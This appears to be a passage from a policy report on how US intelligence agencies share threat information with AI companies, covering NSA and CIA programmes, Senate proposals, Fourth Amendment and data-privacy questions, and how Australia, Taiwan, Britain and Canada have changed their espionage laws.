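The 120-day period ended on October 3, and the agencies have disclosed little about the partnerships since. The September advisory on distillation was one public result of the agencies' work on the threat, though any company could read it. In August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in a voluntary program to test models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

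On December 8 the NSA announced that it was "collaborating with the labs" against foreign services that target their models, research and people. Its statement, published in Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), gave no details of the work. The NSA was also responding to news reports that it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. It denied slowing technology down but did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

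Companies may have reason to be careful when they work with the NSA, which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The agency might sensibly ask a company to delay publishing a dangerous result until banks and hospitals can change their encryption, but it might also want to use the flaw first, and the company could not easily tell which motive was behind the request.

CISA, the civilian agency with the most experience exchanging warnings with businesses, has no visible role in a White House task force on AI security, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA's absence gives the NSA a larger role.

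### The Senate's plans for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the partnerships a firmer basis. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program at the NSA's AI Security Center for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. Section 704 would have the center open a research test-bed to companies and academics for studying AI security and testing models before release. A university team with a new way to extract a model's weights could try it there without attacking a real company. The test-bed would attract good researchers only if the NSA let them publish most of what they find.

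The committee also told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) and the FBI to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies, cloud providers and researchers. The instruction is in the report accompanying the bill. Agencies usually follow such instructions, but they do not have the force of law, and this one has no deadline. The briefings would go with requests for information, which companies could refuse, on five subjects:

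- the use of their products or research by hostile states for hacking, propaganda, weapons design, surveillance or illicit technology transfer;
- signs that someone has broken into a network, an AI system or its supply chain;
- attempts to get into their systems by stealth or fraud to obtain technology, including by distillation;
- sabotage of AI systems or their supply chains;
- any other observations or concerns about malicious or secret foreign activity against AI systems.

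Signs of a break-in or sabotage are mostly technical data about the attacker. But to report that a hostile state is using a chatbot for propaganda, a company has to look at what customers write, and some who write like propagandists will simply hold unpopular opinions. The request for other observations could cover almost anything. The strategy should limit reports of propaganda and other observations to cases with specific evidence that a foreign government is involved.

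The committee recommends giving leading companies and researchers either faster security clearances or one-time access to classified information. It also wants the strategy to use existing channels that give companies legal protection, which in practice would often mean relying on the 2015 law that has repeatedly come close to expiring.

### The CIA's briefings on Chinese AI

The Washington Post reported on December 8 that a new CIA unit was giving American AI companies top-secret intelligence about China's AI work. The briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies its spies are targeting, according to *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026). Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed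 the material is. The CIA declined to comment.

Telling a company what foreign spies want from it is ordinary counterintelligence, but telling it where its foreign competitors are struggling comes close to giving chosen companies stolen secrets, which American governments long said they would not do. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI work* (2026), officials believed that spy agencies existed to protect the country and that sharing secrets this way would distort markets. President Obama restricted the practice in 2014, and President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance described collecting trade secrets for companies' competitive advantage as "not a legitimate objective".

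The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order. Its lawyers could argue that it collected the intelligence for national security and is merely putting it to a second use. NSPM-11 gives this argument some support, because it makes collecting and analyzing foreign AI technology a priority. The CIA also has a precedent from the Cold War, when it gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defense contractors. But those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI companies sell most of their products to the public.

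Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said on December 9 that Beijing was "gravely concerned". She accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets and of having "mischaracterized competition as a security issue". Her complaint is hard to take at face value because Chinese government officers have stolen secrets for Chinese companies. Still, the briefings could make American complaints less convincing. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal commercial secrets for its own companies, and Washington has accused Beijing of breaking that promise ever since. The accusation depends on a distinction between spying for a government and spying for a business, which American officials will find much harder to defend if the CIA passes on a Chinese start-up's training results.

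### Help that grows, or rules that bind

Feith wants to help companies before they are as prominent as OpenAI. He argues that a start-up crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes strategically important, such as when a prototype suddenly works or a new material becomes essential to missile production. The intelligence agencies, together with the FBI and several departments, would watch for start-ups crossing this threshold and offer them a designated contact, threat intelligence, a voluntary security assessment and advice on foreign investors.

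Most of the burden would fall on the government. If one agent could look after 20 start-ups, a thousand start-ups would need 50 agents. The FBI, however, has been cutting its counterintelligence squads. The plan would miss companies that decline the offer or whose importance nobody notices. Founders who could not get a clearance would receive only unclassified help. The search for promising companies could also become a way of monitoring American businesses, so agencies should use public information such as patents and funding announcements.

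The political scientist Arnold's 2025 proposal for military-grade security would instead bind every developer of a high-risk model, including unwilling ones. This is its main advantage, because when a company loses a dangerous model, other people may suffer most of the harm, so its managers have too little reason to pay for protection. But top-secret clearances can take more than six months, and the rule would shut out most noncitizen researchers. It could also keep universities and smaller companies from working on such models at all.

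The two proposals are similar for the largest companies, since Feith would also hold them to security standards. Congress could require the few companies with the most capable models to adopt a few measures, such as two-person approval for access to weights and prompt reporting of serious breaches, without requiring anyone to be a citizen. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, and a reporting rule would have let investigators judge for themselves whether the hacker worked alone.

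### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. If an AI company reads a customer's conversations to protect itself and finds evidence of spying, the amendment does not stop it from calling the FBI. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision about a damaged package that shipping employees had opened, agents may then examine what the company has already seen, but they generally need a warrant to look further.

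A company that searches on the government's behalf can be treated as an agent of the state. Courts consider whether officials encouraged the search or knowingly allowed it, and whether the searcher was mainly serving its own purposes. In 1981 a federal appeals court treated an airline employee as an agent of the state because he had opened a piece of luggage hoping for a reward from drug investigators, who had paid him before. A general hope of winning government contracts would probably not be enough to make an AI company an agent, but a promise of a contract in exchange for searches might be.

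The Fourth Amendment can also apply to a voluntary program. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railroads to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

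Suppose an AI company has a customer in Texas whom the FBI suspects of working for Russia.

| What happens | Whose search it probably is |
|---|---|
| The company notices strange activity, reads his conversations and reports him | The company's |
| The FBI asks the company to read his conversations and report back | The government's, so the FBI normally needs a warrant |
| The NSA describes a Russian technique, and the company searches all accounts for it to protect its models | Probably the company's, but less clearly if the NSA asks for every result |
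| The company's software flags a file that no employee opens, and an FBI agent opens it | Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the agent needs a warrant in similar cases |

A foreign customer abroad generally has no Fourth Amendment protection. Employees have some, but less at work than at home. If the FBI asks a company for permission to search an engineer's work laptop, the company can often consent because it owns the machine, but it cannot consent to a search of her personal phone. If the company pressures her to hand over the phone at the FBI's request, a court may well treat that as a search by the government.

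The companies and agencies could avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping a written record of who asked for what. If a prosecutor later uses the evidence, a judge could check the record to see whether the company acted on its own. The record would not help people who are never charged, because they will probably never learn about the search.

### What happens to customer data after a company shares it

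A company that shares data voluntarily cannot control what happens to it afterward. Suppose it gives the FBI records of 3,000 accounts that seem to belong to a Chinese hacking group, but 40 of them belong to ordinary customers who used the same network service. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the company to remove only personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, so the 40 customers' details may stay in. The government can pass the records to other agencies and use them against hackers and in prosecutions for espionage or trade secret theft. Officials may not use the records to regulate a company's lawful activities, and journalists cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests.

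This secrecy protects the company, but it also keeps the 40 customers from finding out. The telegraph companies that secretly gave the NSA their customers' telegrams for decades had official assurances too. Unlike a Section 702 directive, a voluntary arrangement may never come before a court. An AI company could publish how many accounts it shares with agencies each year. Congress could also require the agencies to delete records of people who turn out to have no link to a foreign government.

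The company also has to trust the agencies to protect its secrets. In November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A file listing the weaknesses of five frontier AI companies would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than most of what it could learn by breaking into one of them.

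### Whether secret help favors large companies

The officials who described the CIA's briefings named five of the largest American developers. These companies can afford cleared staff and secure rooms, and some have hired former intelligence officers who know how to ask for help. A start-up with 30 employees usually has none of this. If the CIA told the five companies that a Chinese laboratory had spent three months on a training method and given up, they could avoid the same mistake, but a start-up that didn't know might spend a large part of its funding repeating it.

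Supporters of the briefings can reply that foreign spies target the largest companies most, and that a secret told to 500 companies will not stay secret. These are reasons to give different companies different warnings about spies, but not to give a few companies an advantage over American competitors. The agencies could share threat warnings as widely as possible, as they did with the September advisory, and pass on foreign companies' technical results only when there is a security reason.

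Congress has been notified of the CIA program, according to one official. It could also ask for an annual list of the companies that received intelligence and the kinds each received. Section 807 of the Senate bill would address the crudest form of favoritism by banning payments for access to classified information, but it would not stop an agency from choosing companies that are politically useful to the president or dropping one that has criticized him.

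## How Britain, Canada, Australia and Taiwan have changed their laws since 2018

Britain, Canada, Australia and Taiwan have rewritten their laws on foreign spying since 2018, settling some questions that Congress is still arguing about. All four have fewer frontier AI companies than the United States. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Canadian universities did much of the early research behind modern AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use.

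### Australia

In June 2018 Australia's parliament created 28 offenses covering espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and theft of trade secrets, according to LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Theft of trade secrets involving a foreign government principal* says that stealing a trade secret for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the thief was working for or with that government, or that the government directed or paid for the theft. American prosecutors only have to show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign state would benefit. An engineer who stole a training method hoping to sell it to Beijing later would probably escape the Australian charge.

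The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, investigates spies but leaves arrests to the police. The Attorney-General must approve each prosecution. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor can read any relevant classified file and compel people to answer questions.

Jake Blight, who became the monitor in 2023, reported on the 2018 laws in July 2026. According to INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), he found that most of the offenses are still necessary but parts of them are too broad or redundant. He was most critical of an espionage offense with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It applies to anyone who deals with information that reaches a foreign government while being reckless about harming national security. Blight told LSJ Online that information reaches foreign governments "every time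 you post something on the internet". A researcher in Melbourne who published a way around the safeguards on an AI system used by the Australian army could therefore face the charge, even if the information was unclassified and she only wanted the army to fix the system.

Blight wants the offense itself to exclude genuine journalism and academic publication, so that researchers don't have to rely on a defense at trial. He also objects to letting a security classification determine whether someone has committed a crime, because tens of thousands of officials can classify a document without recording a reason. The government accepted similar advice from him in an earlier review, but it had not replied to the new report when he spoke to LSJ Online. The Strategist's *2018 offences should be retained in a new age of espionage*, published during his review, argued that Australia had lacked adequate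 laws before 2018. Blight largely accepts that argument, and his 20 recommendations include some new offenses.

The laws have produced one conviction for foreign interference, which did not involve technology. Di Sanh Duong was convicted after arranging a photo opportunity with a government minister in case the minister later became more senior. Blight calls this "preparing to prepare" and would repeal the preparatory offense.

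Australia gave universities guidelines rather than creating new crimes for them. A joint taskforce of universities and government agencies began work in 2019, and the Australian Department of Education's *Guidelines to Counter Foreign Interference in the Australian University Sector* cover governance, training, checks on foreign partners, and cybersecurity. Each university applies the guidelines in proportion to its own risk. A university considering a machine learning project with a foreign laboratory might check who funds the laboratory and whether its own staff hold posts there. In the United States, prosecutors under the China Initiative sometimes took up such questions after the money had been spent. Australian universities depend heavily on fees from foreign students, which gives them some reason to judge a risk low.

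In 2025 Australia also published *The cost of espionage*, an Australian Institute of Criminology report that ASIO's director-general thought might be the first public analysis of its kind. The report estimated that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the financial year 2023–24. The losses it lists separately add up to at most A$4.1 billion, including up to A$1.9 billion from the theft of businesses' intellectual property through hacking. Most of the other A$8.4 billion appears to be what governments, companies and universities spent on protecting themselves, though the institute did not publish a breakdown because it had used classified data. If the estimate does include this spending, it would rise whenever the country spent more on security, even if losses to spies stayed the same.

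ASIO paid for the study and benefits from a high total, but the Australian Institute of Criminology calls the total an underestimate because nobody can put a price on lost military advantage. The A$4.1 billion figure is a better guide to what spies took, though it is also partly guesswork because companies often cannot tell whether a hacker worked for a state.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature created an offense of economic espionage in May 2022 that depends mainly on what someone steals. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act* explains that the information must be a trade secret and involve a "national core critical technology" on a government list. The thief must also have acted for a foreign, Chinese or hostile body, or have meant to use the technology outside Taiwan, so no foreign government has to be involved. The maximum sentence is 12 years, and a court can also fine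 a company whose employee commits the offense at work.

The cabinet sets the list and sends it to the legislature, but does not need its approval. The first list had 22 technologies, including chip processes of 14 nanometers and below (Taipei Times, 2023). By November 2025 there were 42, according to Managing IP's *Taiwan’s recent developments in trade secret protection*. The list is the law's best safeguard, because engineers can look up which technologies carry the heavier penalty. A prosecutor, Liu Yi-chun, complained before it took effect that having to prove both a trade secret and a listed technology would make convictions much harder (Taipei Times, 2023). She preferred South Korea's law, which punishes unauthorized access to a protected technology in itself.

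Prosecutors proved both in the first case to reach a verdict. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent makes chip-manufacturing equipment. From 2023 to 2025, he asked former colleagues for confidential files on the etching machines in TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then its most advanced, to help his new employer win orders. TSMC detected unusual access to the files through its monitoring and filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. Investigators began searches 17 days later, according to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*.

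In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It also convicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan for failing to supervise him. The court fined the company NT$150 million (nearly $5 million) but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount, two-thirds to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected the last of the engineers' appeals on July 30. The engineers' case took little more than a year from TSMC's complaint to the final sentences, whereas Linwei Ding's trial in California began nearly two years after his arrest.

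Chen was trying to sell more etching machines to TSMC, which owned the secrets, so he was not a spy in the usual sense. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier rather than a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than the company and its parent. American prosecutors would probably have had to charge ordinary trade secret theft. Taiwan's judges gave Chen a harsh sentence of ten years, about ten times Ding's, because they thought he had put the island's most important industry at risk.

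TSMC also influenced the sentences. The engineers who received two and three years had confessed and obtained the company's written forgiveness. The engineer who received six years had not been forgiven, although he had also seen particularly sensitive files about a newer process. Many courts reduce sentences for defendants who make peace with their victims, but a company this powerful can easily use its forgiveness to reward or punish former staff.

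In July 2026 prosecutors brought a case closer to the kind the law's supporters had intended it for. They accused a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 documents to impress investors in a planned Chinese company. A Hong Kong man working for a Chinese military office had allegedly recruited him through an intermediary. TSMC recovered the documents before any technology reached China, according to *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026).

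The 2022 changes also require anyone whose work on a core technology has had enough government funding to get permission before visiting China, both during the work and for three years after it ends. A commentary in Taipei Times (2022) accepted the need for the amendments but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology. Taipei Times (2022) quoted a lawmaker from the governing party as saying the new penalties would make Taiwan "a model student in a clean supply chain system", but this does not answer that concern. The funding requirement answers it better, since it exempts many private engineers. Engineers who are covered need a government committee's permission even to visit family in China.

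### Britain

In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped their case against Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, weeks before the trial. Prosecutors had accused them of passing information to China, and both men denied the accusation. Because the alleged conduct ended in early 2023, prosecutors had to rely on the Official Secrets Act 1911, which punishes giving information useful to an "enemy". An appeals court ruled in 2024 that an enemy could be any country that threatened Britain's national security at the time of the offence. The chief prosecutor said he had spent months asking the government for evidence that China met that test but had not received enough.

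In its inquiry *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, a UK parliamentary committee questioned the Attorney General and the deputy national security adviser about the collapse of the prosecution. The committee blamed confusion between officials and prosecutors, and found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to stop the case. The 1911 law made the prosecution depend on how ministers described the country involved, and they may have been reluctant to call a major trading partner an enemy.

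The National Security Act 2023 removed that problem for later cases. It applies to all foreign states, friendly or hostile. Hall (2025), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, explains that most of its offenses require prosecutors to prove a "foreign power condition". They can do this by showing that the defendant acted for a foreign state, or that he intended to benefit one, even if that state did not know of him.

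Section 2 covers trade secrets and carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must prove the foreign power condition and that the defendant knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that he had no authority to take the secret. They do not have to prove harm to Britain. Parliament deliberately left state-owned companies out of the definition of a foreign power, though prosecutors can still argue that a state was acting through one. By contrast, the US Senate's section 810 would treat every organization domiciled in China as an arm of the state.

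Section 3 makes it a crime to help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in Britain, again punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Almost any conduct can count. Someone who introduces an engineer to a spy at a party could be guilty if she intends to help the spy recruit him. The offense is therefore useful against people who find recruits but never handle secrets. In July 2025 a jury convicted Howard Phillips, who had offered personal details about the defense secretary to two men he believed were Russian agents. The men were undercover British officers, and a judge later sentenced Phillips to seven years.

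Hall, a barrister with a high security clearance, worries about people who do not know whom they are helping. He describes someone who finds a flat for an embassy official without realizing it will be a safe house. Under parts of the Act, that person could be guilty if they "ought reasonably" to have known. The government replied in Parliament that the law would not punish people who act unwittingly, and it added words that tie the test to what the defendant already knew. Hall doubts that this wording protects such people enough, because a court would still ask what a reasonable person would have concluded.

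The Attorney General must approve prosecutions, and Hall thinks such discretion generally works well under similar terrorism laws. But he calls it limited comfort for a journalist or academic who wants to know whether her work is legal. The espionage offense in section 1 has no public interest defense. Hall also recommended that the government set a date for publishing statistics on its new powers, which would show how often police use them against people who are never charged.

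Britain opened a foreign influence register in July 2025. Anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics must register. For states on a stricter tier, people must register almost any work they do for them. Ministers initially put only Russia and Iran on that tier, so an engineer doing research for a Chinese ministry had nothing to register unless the work was political. Ministers told critics that the political rules also applied to China, but those rules do little to protect technology.

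Investment screening has probably done more to protect AI. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can block a deal or impose conditions, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. The first deal they blocked was a University of Manchester licence that would have given a Beijing company computer vision technology. In the year to March 2025, the government received more than 1,100 notifications and issued final orders on 17 deals. Founders complain that the process delays investment they need quickly. The government replies that it clears most deals within 30 working days, and in 2025 it proposed narrowing the definition of AI.

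A small company may have nobody who understands any of this. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, and Britain's cybersecurity agency publish *Secure Innovation*, a free guide for start-ups. It tells founders to put one person in charge of security, identify their most valuable secrets, and check investors before showing them anything important. The advice is sensible and costs little to follow, and MI5 does not have to decide which start-ups should receive it. The United States and Britain's other close intelligence partners have published their own versions.

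### Canada

Until 2024 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could tell a company in general terms that foreign spies were interested in its industry, but it could seldom share classified details except as part of an operation to reduce a particular threat. The Countering Foreign Interference Act, which Parliament passed in June 2024, allows CSIS to share intelligence with any person or organization to help them resist threats, on two main conditions. CSIS must already have given the information to a relevant government department, and the information must not identify any Canadian, person in Canada or Canadian organization other than the recipient.

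CSIS could therefore tell an AI start-up in Toronto that a buyer in Dubai was a front for a Chinese military laboratory. It could not use this power to tell the start-up that one of its engineers was meeting a Chinese intelligence officer, which the company would probably want to know even more. To name the engineer, CSIS could ask the public safety minister to decide that disclosure was essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighed the invasion of the engineer's privacy. CSIS would then have to report the disclosure to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. It could also take the case to the police.

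CSIS director Dan Rogers said in November 2025 that the service had warned several Canadian companies that European firms trying to buy their goods were fronts for Russian agents, and that the companies had refused to sell. The warnings did not require CSIS to accuse anyone in Canada, and the companies could act on them immediately.

Civil liberties groups objected that Parliament had passed the law in less than seven weeks, and that a secret warning could cost someone a job without any chance to reply. The government pointed to the ban on sharing personal information. This ban protects people well in a company of 5,000, but less well in a university laboratory with one Iranian student. If CSIS warned the laboratory about Iranian interest in its work, the professor might quietly keep the student away from the best projects.

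The review agency can see almost everything CSIS holds, apart from cabinet secrets. It investigates complaints and publishes edited versions of its reviews, but CSIS does not have to follow its recommendations. The Iranian student could complain only if she suspected that a warning had caused her trouble. The agency has the access to find such cases itself, by checking a sample of warnings and asking what the recipients did afterward.

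### What the United States could copy

| Country | Who leads at home | Who may brief companies | Who reviews the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | ASIO investigates and police make arrests | ASIO | An inspector-general and a parliamentary committee; the monitor reviews the laws |
| Taiwan | The Investigation Bureau investigates and the National Security Bureau coordinates | The Investigation Bureau | Courts and the legislature |
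| Britain | MI5 investigates and police make arrests | MI5, partly through its protective security arm | A judicial commissioner, a tribunal and a parliamentary committee; Hall's office reviews the laws |
| Canada | CSIS investigates and police make arrests | CSIS, under the 2024 conditions | The review agency and a committee of parliamentarians |
| United States | The FBI investigates and makes arrests, but cannot direct other agencies | Several agencies, each under its own rules | Congress, inspectors general and the FISA court; the privacy board has one member |

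A British or Australian start-up that suspects a spy can tell more easily than an American one which agency to contact, because each country has one lead service. But the British case against Cash and Berry still failed, because prosecutors and the officials advising ministers could not agree on what to say about China. In 2004 the American commission on the September 11 attacks considered recommending a domestic service like MI5 and decided against it. Moving thousands of FBI agents into a new agency would disrupt their work for years, and Congress can improve information sharing without creating one.

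Canada's conditions for sharing would be much easier to copy because they don't depend on its parliamentary system. Congress could add them to the Senate's pilot program for giving intelligence to AI companies, so that agencies could warn a company about a foreign buyer or hacker but would need higher approval to name an American. Congress could also require an outside body to check a sample of the warnings.

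The reviewers in Britain and Australia have an advantage over the American privacy board because a single reviewer does not need a quorum. Both have publicly criticized their governments' laws after reading secret files. Congress could create a similar post, but a president who has removed members of the privacy board might also remove an unwelcome reviewer. The post would work only if the courts or political custom protected the reviewer from removal.

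Congress could improve American trade secret law by adopting a list like Taiwan's. The penalty would then rise for stealing certain technologies, whoever received them, rather than because a start-up is in Shenzhen. Engineers would know the risk in advance, and their ancestry or new employer's address would matter less. The list would be easier to write for chips, which have measurable features such as the 14-nanometer threshold, than for training methods, which change every few months. A vague entry such as "advanced AI algorithms" would lose most of the benefit.

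The broadest foreign offenses would be hard to adopt in the United States. The First Amendment would probably prevent prosecutors from using anything like Australia's 20-year offense against a researcher who published unclassified work. A version of Britain's section 3 might survive a constitutional challenge if it required intent, since the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on giving even peaceful advice to terrorist groups. Travel permits like Taiwan's would face serious constitutional objections in the United States. Taiwan can justify them more easily because it faces the threat of a Chinese invasion.

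Some of the arrangements also depend on having few institutions to deal with. Australia has only about 40 universities, so their leaders can meet with ASIO to agree on guidelines. Taiwan's most valuable secrets are concentrated in TSMC, which can afford to monitor its files closely and which prosecutors have good reason to take seriously. The United States has more than 180 universities in its top research category and thousands of AI start-ups. Officials could not deal with each of them personally, even if the FBI restored every counterintelligence job it has cut.
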